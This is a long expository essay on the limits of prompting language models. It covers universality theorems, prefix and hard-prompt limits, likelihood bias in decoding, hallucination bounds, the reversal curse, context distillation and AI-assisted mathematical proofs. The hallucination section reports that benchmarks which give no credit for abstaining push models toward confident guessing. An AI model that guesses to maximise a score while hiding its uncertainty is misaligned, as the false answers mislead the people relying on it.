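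This kind of universality is weak evidence about what pretraining achieves. In *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, Hsu and Lai (2026) showed that a one-layer attention network with random, untrained weights can approximate a broad class of smooth functions when given the right soft prompt. The prompt holds everything specific to the task. It may need to be long or contain very large numbers, and whoever writes it has to know the target function already.

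Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Ask, and it shall be given*, proved a similar result for prompts made of ordinary tokens. They constructed a single transformer that can compute anything a computer can, given the right prompt. The prompt is a program for a simple machine with two tapes of zeros and ones. Each instruction makes the machine move along a tape, write a digit, stop, or jump to another instruction if the current cell holds a certain digit. The transformer runs the program by writing down each step and reconstructing the state of the tapes from this record.

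The construction is also efficient. A computation that takes *t* steps on a standard multi-tape machine takes at most about *t* log *t* written steps. The result would not hold without written steps, for the reasons given by the theorems on chain of thought.

Qiu and colleagues' theorem is consistent with the counting argument because it sets no limit on the length of the prompt. A program that reproduces 2,000 random answers has to contain them in some form. The theorem also assumes exact arithmetic and a version of attention that looks only at the highest-scoring positions. Ordinary attention always gives some weight to the other positions, and Petrov points out that it can't keep concentrating on the highest-scoring ones as the context becomes very long.

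### What a prefix leaves unchanged

Petrov's thesis also contains a negative result, from work with Torr and Bibi in 2023. In a given attention layer, a prefix can't change how strongly a position attends to one part of the user's text relative to another. Suppose a position gives 60% of its attention to one word and 40% to a second. If a prefix takes half of the attention, the words get 30% and 20%, still in a ratio of three to two. With a prefix of one vector, the layer's output becomes

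$$\text{new output} = a\,v + (1-a) \times \text{old output}$$

Here *a* is the share of attention that the prefix takes, and *v* is a vector that depends only on the prefix. The prefix shifts the output in a fixed direction, and a longer prefix provides more directions. The result also covers ordinary prompts, at least in the first layer, because any such prompt has an equivalent prefix.

Petrov tested the effect on small transformers. A model with one layer and one attention head had learned to sort ten digits in ascending order with 91% accuracy. Training all its weights to sort in descending order gave 85% accuracy, but training only a prefix gave 0%. The model had learned to attend to small digits first, and the prefix couldn't reverse this.

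Prefixes worked much better when the model already had the necessary skills. Another model had learned to sort digits in ascending order, sort them in descending order, add one to each digit, and add two to each digit. Without a prefix, it had no indication of which task to do, so it got each right about a quarter of the time. A prefix raised accuracy on the chosen task to between 90% and 98%. With a deeper model, a prefix could also combine two tasks, sorting the digits and adding one to each, with 93% accuracy.

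The same deeper model reached only 1% on counting how often each digit appeared. In a smaller model, training a few added weights gave 92% on this task, while training a prefix with the same number of trainable values gave 0%, so the number of trainable values doesn't explain the failure.

The theorem is weaker for a whole network than for one layer. A prefix changes the first layer's output, which is the second layer's input, so it can indirectly change what later layers attend to. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) reports that prefixes substantially changed attention patterns in real language models, and that longer prefixes changed them more. The prefixes still performed badly, which suggests fixed attention isn't the main cause.

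In extreme cases, a model's weights can also make a task impossible whatever the prompt. *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (2023) constructs a transformer that no soft prompt of any length can make reproduce a certain pair of training examples, although adjusting the weights of its later layers would make it do so.

### Coins that an ideal predictor can't imitate

Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, studied a perfect learner instead of a particular network. They used the Bayesian account of prompting, in which a prompt is evidence about the task. Their main example is a predictor trained on sequences of coin flips, where each coin has its own chance of landing heads and every chance from 0 to 100% is equally common. After *h* heads and *t* tails, the ideal prediction for the next flip is

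$$p(\text{heads}) = \frac{h+1}{h+t+2}$$

A prompt can specialize this predictor to one coin. If the coin lands heads 20% of the time, a prompt with 20 heads and 80 tails puts the predicted probability of heads at 21/102, or 20.6%, and a longer prompt brings it closer to 20%.

No prompt can make it ideal for a mixture of two coins, one that lands heads 20% of the time and one that does so 80% of the time. Suppose someone picks one of the two at random and keeps flipping it. An ideal predictor for this mixture would start at 50%, move to 68% after one head and level off at 80% after many. The table compares it with the original predictor after two different prompts:

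| Predictor | Before any flips | After one head | After ten heads |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ideal for the two coins | 50% | 68% | 80% |
| Original, empty prompt | 50% | 67% | 92% |
| Original, prompt of five heads and five tails | 50% | 54% | 73% |

With an empty prompt, the predictor still gives weight to coins that nearly always land heads. A prompt with equal numbers of heads and tails shifts its predictions toward a fair coin, so it adapts too slowly to new flips. Adding more flips to the prompt can only concentrate probability around one bias, while the task requires two separate ones. In the experiments, soft prompts couldn't fully overcome this limit either, but training the weights could.

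Genewein and colleagues also argue that prompting may fail on tasks that require behaviour unlike anything in the training mix. Predicting an unfamiliar coin is not such a task, since the predictor has learned a rule that covers all coins. They acknowledge that it is hard to say which tasks these are for a leading language model, because nobody can describe its training mix exactly. Real models also differ from ideal predictors. For example, soft prompts got untrained transformers to predict coin flips well, which nothing learned in training can explain.

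### Searching for the best hard prompt

Practical prompt search uses examples and trial and error. *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves that it is NP-complete to decide whether there is a good enough prompt of limited length made of ordinary tokens. Anyone can check a proposed prompt quickly, but a fast method of always deciding correctly whether one exists would also give a fast method for every other problem whose solutions are quick to check. Finding the best prompt is at least as difficult as this decision, so it is NP-hard.

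The proof turns the logic problem 3-SAT into a prompting problem. A 3-SAT formula is a list of conditions such as "*x* is true, or *y* is false, or *z* is true", and the problem is whether some choice of values satisfies all of them. Yu and colleagues construct a transformer with one token for each variable. A variable counts as true if its token makes up a large enough share of the prompt, and false if the token is absent. The required answer has one token for each condition, and the model gives it a probability of at least 50% only if the prompt satisfies every condition. Apart from two simple cases that a program can check separately, a prompt that reaches this probability exists exactly when the formula has a solution.

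NP-hardness concerns the worst case. The proof builds a new transformer for each formula, so it doesn't show that finding the best prompt is hard for any particular trained model. Yu and colleagues also note that the result doesn't apply to methods that settle for a locally good prompt, as practical methods do. NP-hardness also doesn't show that the search takes exponential time. Showing that would require a further assumption, which was usually the exponential time hypothesis until OpenAI refuted it in October 2026.

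### Prompts that are too short or too long

Yu and colleagues also proved that hard prompts are incomplete, meaning that for some sets of questions, no transformer of the kind they study can reliably produce every possible set of answers, even if the prompt may grow as a power of the answer's length. Their proof uses two questions whose effects become harder to distinguish as the prompt gets longer. The result depends on the answers having no maximum length. If they have one and the designer knows the questions in advance, a suitable transformer exists.

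Two further theorems describe what happens as answers get longer. If the prompt grows much more slowly than the answer, for example as the square root of the answer's length, the prompt's effect on the average loss per token shrinks towards zero. If the prompt grows much faster than the answer, the model can give nearly the same response to different questions that have the same length and end in the same token. Both effects occur because attention spreads over more and more text. Prompts whose length is proportional to the answer's can avoid both problems, though Yu and colleagues proved this only for certain transformers.

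The theorem on short prompts is easy to overinterpret because it concerns average loss per token. If a prompt doubles the probability of a 1,000-token answer, that average falls by only about 0.0007 nats. A short prompt can matter a great deal while barely changing the average loss, as the word "Okay" did for Olmo. The theorems also don't establish how long an answer must be before the effects appear in a real model.

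Yu and colleagues tried three kinds of prompt on 90 AIME competition problems. The short prompt asked for a strict, step-by-step proof. The medium prompt gave the main idea of the solution to that problem, in about a tenth of the solution's length. The long prompt contained the ideas for all 90 problems. The table shows how many problems each model solved in one attempt:

| Model | No prompt | Short | Medium | Long |
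|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen-7B | 12 | 12 | 42 | 30 |
| Qwen-14B | 19 | 19 | 72 | 61 |
| LLaMA-70B | 30 | 30 | 75 | 59 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 59 | 59 | 84 | 77 |

The long prompt sometimes led a model to apply the idea meant for a different problem, which fits the theory. But the medium prompt was better than the short one mainly because it included part of the solution, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of length. Surprisingly, the short prompt never changed the total, though sampling alone usually causes small differences.

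### How many examples a prompt needs

A prompt that works on the examples used to choose it may fail on new ones. Yu and colleagues proved a bound on this gap for *N* random examples, prompts of up to *L* tokens and a vocabulary of *T* tokens. With probability 1 − δ, the gap for every such prompt is at most

$$\frac{\sqrt{8L\ln(T+1)}+\sqrt{0.5\ln(1/\delta)}}{\sqrt{N}}$$

The number of examples must therefore grow in proportion to the length of the prompt. With too few examples, there are enough possible prompts that one could fit the examples by memorising them. Yu and colleagues constructed a model in which this happens, so no guarantee that covers all models can require far fewer examples.

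Such guarantees require far more examples than people use in practice. For a 100-token prompt and a vocabulary of 50,000, this formula requires nearly 890,000 examples to guarantee a gap of at most ten points with 95% confidence. A standard bound for choosing from a finite set of candidates requires about 54,000. By comparison, the prompt optimiser GEPA never needed a budget of more than 7,051 runs. The bounds are this large because they cover every possible prompt, including gibberish that happens to fit the examples. Confirming that a sensible instruction works takes far fewer examples if someone wrote it before seeing them.

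### A pain scale as a narrow channel

Even a perfect model can't use information it doesn't receive. In *On the Limits of Prompt-Conditioned Language Models as General-Purpose Solvers*, Mguni, Ma and Wang (2026) treat prompting as communication through a channel of limited capacity. If the possible tasks differ in more ways than the channel can convey, some of them will be indistinguishable from the prompt, and more training data or a larger model won't change that.

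In their example, a patient's pain has a true severity θ, anywhere from 0 to 1 with equal probability, but the patient reports it on a ten-point scale. Patients with severities of 0.61 and 0.69 both report a 7. The ideal prediction for treatment is a bell curve centred on θ with variance σ². If the model centres its own curve on μ instead, its loss, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is (θ − μ)²/2σ². The best it can do is to choose the middle of the reported interval. Severity within an interval of width 0.1 has a variance of 0.1²/12, so the average loss can't fall below

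$$\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\times\frac{0.1^2}{12}=\frac{1}{2400\,\sigma^2}$$

With σ = 0.1, this floor is about 0.04. A hundred-point scale would divide it by 100, if patients could judge their pain that finely. The floor comes from the coarse report, so a doctor with the same information would face the same limit. Mguni and colleagues suggest that images or external memory could convey more, although a model still has to compress them into an internal representation of limited size.

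Restrictions on what the model may output set a second floor on the divergence. Suppose the true probability that a patient needs urgent care is 90%, but a safety rule stops the model from stating more than 60%. Even if the model's unrestricted estimate would be exactly right, the closest permitted answer leaves a divergence of about 0.23. A clearer description of the case won't help if the rule is fixed, but it might if the rule applies only when certain evidence is missing.

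### "Some model" and "this model"

The universality theorems and the prefix limits answer different questions. In symbols, where *M* is a model, *f* a function and *P* a prompt, the positive theorems have the form

$$\exists M\;\forall f\;\exists P:\; M \text{ with } P \text{ computes } f$$

They say that some model exists which the right prompt can turn to any function in a broad class. The negative results start from a given model and find a function that no prompt can make it compute:

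$$\text{for this } M,\;\exists f\;\forall P:\; M \text{ with } P \text{ does not compute } f$$

The two results can both be true because they concern different transformers, an explanation Petrov also gives in the thesis. The universal transformer works through the way the input attends to the prefix, so it doesn't need to change how parts of the input attend to one another. An ordinary trained model may not have the weights for this. Petrov leaves open whether training can produce a universal model, and whether any model trained on internet text is one.

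The order of these choices doesn't explain every difference. Yu and colleagues' incompleteness theorem covers every transformer of a certain kind, not just one trained model, so it seems to conflict with Qiu and colleagues' construction. But the two results rest on different assumptions. Qiu and colleagues' transformer can pick out a single position in a text of any length, whereas attention in Yu and colleagues' transformers spreads out. Qiu and colleagues also let the model write as many steps as it needs before its answer, while Yu and colleagues require the output to match a specified answer.

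### Tools, dialogue and written reasoning

Most of these theorems describe a fixed prompt followed by a question. The counting argument still holds when the model writes out its reasoning, because written reasoning can't supply missing information. Written reasoning does help with tasks that have a short description but take many steps to carry out, such as testing whether a number is prime.

A tool can bring in new information. A model with a 100-token prompt can reproduce any key of 2,000 answers if it can read the key from a file. The missing bits come from the file, and the person or program that wrote it had to supply them. The count of bits must then include everything that enters the context from outside.

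Dialogue also widens the channel. If the model asks a patient who reported a 7 whether the pain is in the upper or lower half of that range, an accurate answer halves the interval and cuts the error floor to a quarter. Three such questions would cut it to a sixty-fourth. These questions help only if the patient can tell the two halves apart, and they don't lower a floor caused by restrictions on outputs.

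The limit on attention within a layer still applies each time a model produces a token, but it constrains a whole chain of reasoning less. A model that can sort only in ascending order might produce a descending list by writing the ascending one first and then copying it backwards, if it has learned to copy that way. The prompt has then changed the text that the model attends to, which a prefix can't do in a single pass.

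A harness can also give each question a different prompt, whereas Yu and colleagues assume that every question comes with the same one. In their AIME test, a retrieval program that found the right idea for each problem would turn the long prompt back into the medium one. That would raise the number of problems Qwen-7B solves from 30 to as many as 42. The system's success would then depend on the search as well as the model.

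## Knowledge, correctness and lasting learning

A well-chosen prompt may not be able to remove weaknesses that come from what pretraining rewards or what its data contain. The third limit on the list is that training rewards text for being likely rather than correct. One way to test this is to use a task with exactly one right answer, such as decoding a shift cipher, where the likelihood of the text should make no difference.

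### Likely answers and correct answers

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, asked GPT-4 to decode messages written in shift ciphers. It decoded 51% correctly when the answer was a likely sequence of words, but 13% when the answer was unlikely. When it had to reverse the order of a list of words, it scored 97% if the result was a likely sentence and 53% if it wasn't.

Wrong answers could still be fluent. GPT-4 correctly decoded the message "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" when its letters were shifted by 13. With a shift of 12, which is over 100 times rarer on the web, GPT-4 decoded the same message as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

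Bayes' rule suggests an explanation:

$$p(\text{answer} \mid \text{code}) \propto p(\text{code} \mid \text{answer})\; p(\text{answer})$$

Suppose a model decodes imperfectly, and the coded letters seem to fit the right answer 20 times better than a wrong one. If the wrong answer is 100 times more common in ordinary text, the model still treats it as five times more likely than the right one. With a perfect decoder, the wrong answer would not fit the code at all, so it wouldn't matter how common either answer was.

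Written reasoning should therefore help, because it makes the decoding more exact. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated part of the study with a preview version of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. Its accuracy on the ciphers ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely. Both figures are much higher than GPT-4's, but the gap between them is no smaller. o1 also tended to write more reasoning tokens when the answer was unlikely.

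Rare task variants caused o1 less trouble than rare answers. It formed acronyms from the second letter of each word almost as accurately as from the first (99.9% versus 100%), though using the second letter took far more tokens. Sorting words in reverse alphabetical order was clearly harder for it than ordinary sorting only when all the words began with the same letter.

These percentages are a poor guide to current models, since o1's preview version dates from September 2024. As a possible remedy, McCoy and colleagues suggest giving the model a component that makes no probability judgments, such as a tool that runs Python code. A decoding program works the same way on likely and unlikely sentences, so the model only has to write the program correctly and copy out the result.

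### Facts that appear once

A coded message contains everything the model needs to decode it, but a question about someone's birthday doesn't contain the date. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes asking DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and telling it to answer only if it knew. The model gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

They argue that pretraining would produce such errors even if every statement in the training text were true. A base model learns to continue text the way its training text does. If a date usually follows the words "was born on", the model will usually supply one, including for people it has never read about. Birthdays follow no pattern, so the model can't work out the right date.

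To estimate how often this happens, Kalai and colleagues use a method that goes back to Alan Turing. Suppose a birdwatcher records 1,000 sightings, and 200 are of species that appear only once in the record. The chance that the next sighting is of a new species is then about 20%. In the same way, if 20% of the birthday statements in the training text are about people whose birthday appears only once, about 20% of further questions from the same source will be about people whose birthday is missing from that text. Kalai and colleagues therefore expect a base model to state false birthdays at least 20% of the time.

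Their theorem gives the exact bound, which holds with a probability of at least 99%:

$$\text{error rate} \ge s - \frac{2}{E} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

Here *s* is the share of training examples about facts that appear only once, *E* is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question (364 for a birthday), and *N* is the number of training examples. δ measures how far the model's probabilities depart from those of the training text. With *s* = 20%, 100 million examples and δ = 0, the error rate is at least about 18%.

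The theorem allows for a model that has memorised every fact that appears only once in its training data. The number of such facts matters here only because it indicates how many others are missing from the data. A model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors, but its δ is large because ordinary text doesn't read like that. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero, but post-training can raise it again, so a finished model doesn't have to make these errors.

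### Asking for "I don't know"

Post-training has not eliminated false answers, and Kalai and colleagues blame the way developers test their models. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for "I don't know", so even a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores better on average. Optimising a model for these scores therefore favours guessing.

They propose stating a penalty in the prompt. The model should answer only if its confidence is above a threshold *t*. A right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns zero, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If the model is right with probability *p*, the expected score for answering is

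$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

The expected score from answering is positive only when the confidence *p* is greater than the threshold *t*. With a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer loses nine points. On average, answering then gains half a point at 95% confidence and loses one point at 80%.

The rule works as intended only if the model can judge its own chances. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra chose mathematical conjectures and stated its odds of solving each one. The odds were useful for ranking the problems but badly wrong as probabilities. A user could still choose a cut-off from the model's past results, but asking the model for 90% confidence may not produce 90% accuracy. The study covered only problems to which the model gave at least even odds, and judging whether it can solve a conjecture may differ from judging whether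 it remembers a fact.

A plain instruction to abstain can work well when the prompt lacks evidence it should have contained. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) tested such an instruction on 50 questions. It cut false answers to zero for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, but both models also refused 10% of the questions they could have answered. With only 50 questions, a model with a true error rate of 4% would make no errors 13% of the time. It also seems easier for a model to detect that a passage lacks an answer than to detect that its own weights do, and DeepSeek-V3 failed at the second task.

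Training can make abstention more dependable, although a user who is told "I don't know" still lacks the fact. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) added a reward for "I don't know" to reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. Moderate rewards for abstaining significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, especially in larger models.

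### The reversal curse

The fourth limit is that a model's knowledge stops at its training data. In practice the boundary is less clear, because a model can learn a fact and still fail to use it. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". Some facts gave the name first and others gave the description first, each in 30 wordings. The table shows how often the largest GPT-3 completed the fact correctly:

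| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---:|---:|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

A model trained only on the wording "Barrington directed the film" could not name the film's director. It didn't even give her name a higher probability than a random name. Using larger models, more wordings or more data did not help. The likely reason is that training made the description more probable after the name, but never required the model to predict the name from the description.

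The models could reverse a statement when it was in the prompt, even though they could not reverse one they had learned in training. Berglund and colleagues gave the models three solved examples, then put each statement in the prompt and asked for it in the other order. Every size of GPT-3 scored between 97% and 100%, including one with only 350 million parameters.

GPT-4 showed a similar gap on real facts. It could name a parent of a celebrity 79% of the time, but when asked for the child of a parent it had named, it gave the celebrity only 33% of the time, even with ten tries. This evidence is weaker because nobody outside OpenAI knows what GPT-4 was trained on, and its post-training may have discouraged answers about private individuals. But Llama base models, which had no such post-training, also did much better at naming parents than children.

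Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, made the comparison stricter by putting the whole set of invented facts into the context of Gemini 1.5 Flash. The model reversed them almost perfectly this way, while a version fine-tuned on the same facts scored near zero. In-context learning had a smaller advantage when the facts were written in nonsense words, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon". Fine-tuning also did better than chance on reversals when the facts were part of a larger system of categories, perhaps because the answer could also be inferred from related facts.

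Supplying a fact in the prompt therefore fills a gap in the weights and also lets the model use the fact more flexibly than if it had learned it in training. But someone has to know which fact to supply. A retrieval program can use the title of Barrington's film to find the sentence about her, if that sentence is in its documents.

### Stored but out of reach

A model may also have the fact in its weights and need only a better cue. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as encoded if the model could usually supply it when given the passage before it in the article. They counted it as known if the model could usually answer four questions about it, two of them in the reverse direction.

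GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had encoded 95–98% of the facts tested, but could not recall 25–33% of them without a chain of thought. When the models reasoned first, they recalled 40–65% of the facts they had encoded but could not recall directly. Reverse questions were harder than direct ones, but this difference disappeared when the models could choose from a list of answers. So the weights contained the link between the two halves of a fact, but the reverse question was a poor cue for recalling it.

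The definitions make the gap look wider, because a fact counted as encoded if the model passed either of two tests, but as known only if it passed all four tests. The preceding passage could also help a model guess. Wikipedia is probably in every large model's training data, so the result doesn't extend to obscure or recent facts.

*Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute* (2026) describes how a model can use reasoning to answer a reverse question. The model proposes candidate names, then checks what it remembers about each one, which turns the reverse question into several direct ones. This helped on strict reversals, but putting the facts in the context still worked best.

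### From the context into the weights

The fifth limit is that a model keeps nothing it learns in use, so facts in the context are available only while the harness keeps supplying them. Long contexts also take a lot of computation. If a company puts a 100,000-token manual in the prompt for each of 1,000 questions, the model has to process 100 million tokens, unless the software stores some of that work. *Towards Evolving Context Parameterization for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models make less use of evidence far from the beginning or end of a long input. Notes and playbooks last longer than a conversation, but the model has to read them again each time it uses them.

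Context distillation instead trains the model to behave as though the text were still in its prompt. *RoDeL* (2026) describes a common version, in which the same base model acts as both teacher and student:

1. A question-writing model reads the document and generates questions about it.
2. The teacher answers each question with the document in its context.
3. The student sees the questions without the document, and training adjusts a small set of added weights until its predictions match the teacher's.

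If *C* is the document, *q* a question and φ the added weights, training minimises the average over all the questions of

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\cdot \mid C, q)\;\|\;p_\phi(\cdot \mid q)\big)$$

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the student's predictions match the teacher's. Afterwards the student can answer questions about the manual without reading it.

How well a model learns new facts depends heavily on the training material. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026) reported 89% accuracy on new knowledge when the teacher saw both an article and a worked answer to the question, and substantially lower accuracy when it saw only the article. Lampinen and colleagues used a related method against the reversal curse. They had a model draw inferences from the facts in its context, including reversals, and added these to the training data. The fine-tuned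 model then reversed the invented celebrity facts almost as well as a model with the facts in its context. Fine-tuning gained this flexibility only with the extra computation needed to generate the inferences beforehand.

Repeated updates are harder. *Context Distillation as Latent Memory Management* (2026) warns that writing one document after another into the same weights can cause severe forgetting of earlier ones. It also argues that even if every update were perfect, the student would behave like the original model with all the documents in its prompt, so irrelevant ones could distract it as they would in a long context.

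Other projects address parts of this problem. *Cortex* (2026) retrains on old questions with each update, along with general questions that help preserve the model's other abilities. *Doc-to-LoRA* (2026) trains a second network to convert a document directly into weight changes, so each document doesn't need its own training run. However, according to *Towards Evolving Context Parameterization for Large Language Models*, that method was not designed to update what it has already stored. All of these methods get around the fifth limit by changing the model's weights, which prompting leaves fixed.

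### The critics of 2025

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in June 2025 that models' lack of continual learning was a central obstacle to replacing human workers. He said people become valuable at work largely by building up context and learning from their own mistakes. He compared prompting to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after the first mistake and expecting the next one to play well just from reading notes on what went wrong.

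Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, made a broader objection in an interview with Patel that September. He argued that language models learn to predict what people would say, not what will happen in the world. In his view, they have no goal and therefore no standard for whether an action was right, so they cannot learn from its result. He expected systems that learn from experience to overtake language models.

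In November, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Patel that models generalise much worse than people do. He compared a model to a student who practises for 10,000 hours to win programming contests, and said that another student who does well after 100 hours will probably have the better career.

Patel replied to Sutton that imitation and learning from experience can work together, because imitating people gives a model a starting point for trial and error. Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards fits this description, since a program's tests provide a standard that doesn't depend on what people would say. GPT-6 Astra also worked out the rules of the ARC-AGI-3 games by acting and observing, which counts against a strong form of Sutton's objection.

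But Astra's weights did not change while it played, and it did much worse when the harness discarded its earlier reasoning. This supports Patel's complaint about lasting learning. Context distillation could eventually address that complaint if it can add years of experience without erasing earlier learning. Sutskever's objection is harder to test with benchmarks, because a high score may reflect extensive practice on similar problems.

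### The appetite for text

Sutskever's comparison is also relevant to the sixth limit, that a model needs far more text than a person does. Someone who hears or reads 30,000 words a day for 20 years takes in about 220 million words, or roughly 300 million tokens. GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens, about a thousand times as many.

Prompting cannot reduce that number, because the model reads the prompt after pretraining is over. It can, however, reduce the number of labelled examples that a new task needs, sometimes from thousands to a handful. This efficiency depends on the expensive pretraining that came first.

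Developers try to get more training out of the text they have. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on text in both directions while keeping names intact, so that "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw" would also appear as "Warsaw in born was Marie Curie". This doubles the number of training tokens. With the same text, these models beat standard ones on ordinary tasks, and with the same amount of computation they did far better on questions that reverse the order in which a fact was stated.

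Models can also write new training text, such as the synthetic reasoning in Olmo's mid-training data, and reinforcement learning lets a model train on its own attempts. These methods reduce the need for more human writing, but they don't let a model learn from as little data as a child does, since the models that generate the new text have usually trained on trillions of tokens.

### Proofs that were not in the training text

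A common argument against language models is that they can only recombine their training text. Mathematics provides a good test, because a proof of an open problem can't have been in that text.

In 2025, the evidence against this argument was modest. Mathematicians tried AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system for improving programs by automatic search, on 67 problems. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that the system slightly improved on the best known solution to 23 of them and matched it on 36. One of the mathematicians, Javier Gómez-Serrano, noted that an expert in the area might have obtained any one of these results.

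The results from 2026 are much more significant. In August, Anthropic reported that an unreleased version of Claude had made progress on the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. If the conjecture is true, all the "non-trivial" zeros of a certain function lie on one line. Drawing on decades of research by mathematicians, Claude raised the share of these zeros proved to lie on the line from at least 41.6% to at least 67.2%. In September, an internal OpenAI model proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* describes this as only the second solution to one of the seven Millennium Prize problems.

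On 20 November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced that he and Claude had proved the full Riemann hypothesis. The proof is a library of about 17 million lines of Lean, a proof-checking language. Yates (2026) pointed out in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* that people still had to confirm that the theorem in the code was the Riemann hypothesis. The Lean Focused Research Organization and the Mathlib Initiative endorsed the proof the next day.

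These proofs refute the claim that a model can't produce anything beyond its training text. A weaker claim, that the models combined known ideas in new ways, may be true, but it also describes much of what mathematicians do. It is harder to argue that AI only solves problems that happen to suit it. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's observation that people had often named this problem in advance as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI.

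The proofs are weaker evidence on the other limits. A proof follows from axioms and earlier theorems, so it needs a lot of reasoning but no new facts about the world. Mathematics also has an unusually reliable check, since Lean can reject a plausible but wrong argument, and nothing comparable exists for a biography or a medical opinion. Finally, proving a theorem doesn't mean the model will retain the method in its next conversation.

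The proofs came from systems that combine pretraining, reinforcement learning and long runs, and people contributed too. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge steered the search, which began in a simpler mathematical setting and moved to one where two ideas could perhaps be combined. By his account, Claude made a crucial suggestion near the end. His guidance reached Claude as text in its context, so prompting contributed to the result, but Claude could use that guidance because of years of training. The wording of a prompt may matter even at this level. Gómez-Serrano found that AlphaEvolve seemed to do better when the prompt included encouragement such as "You can do this", but did not know why.
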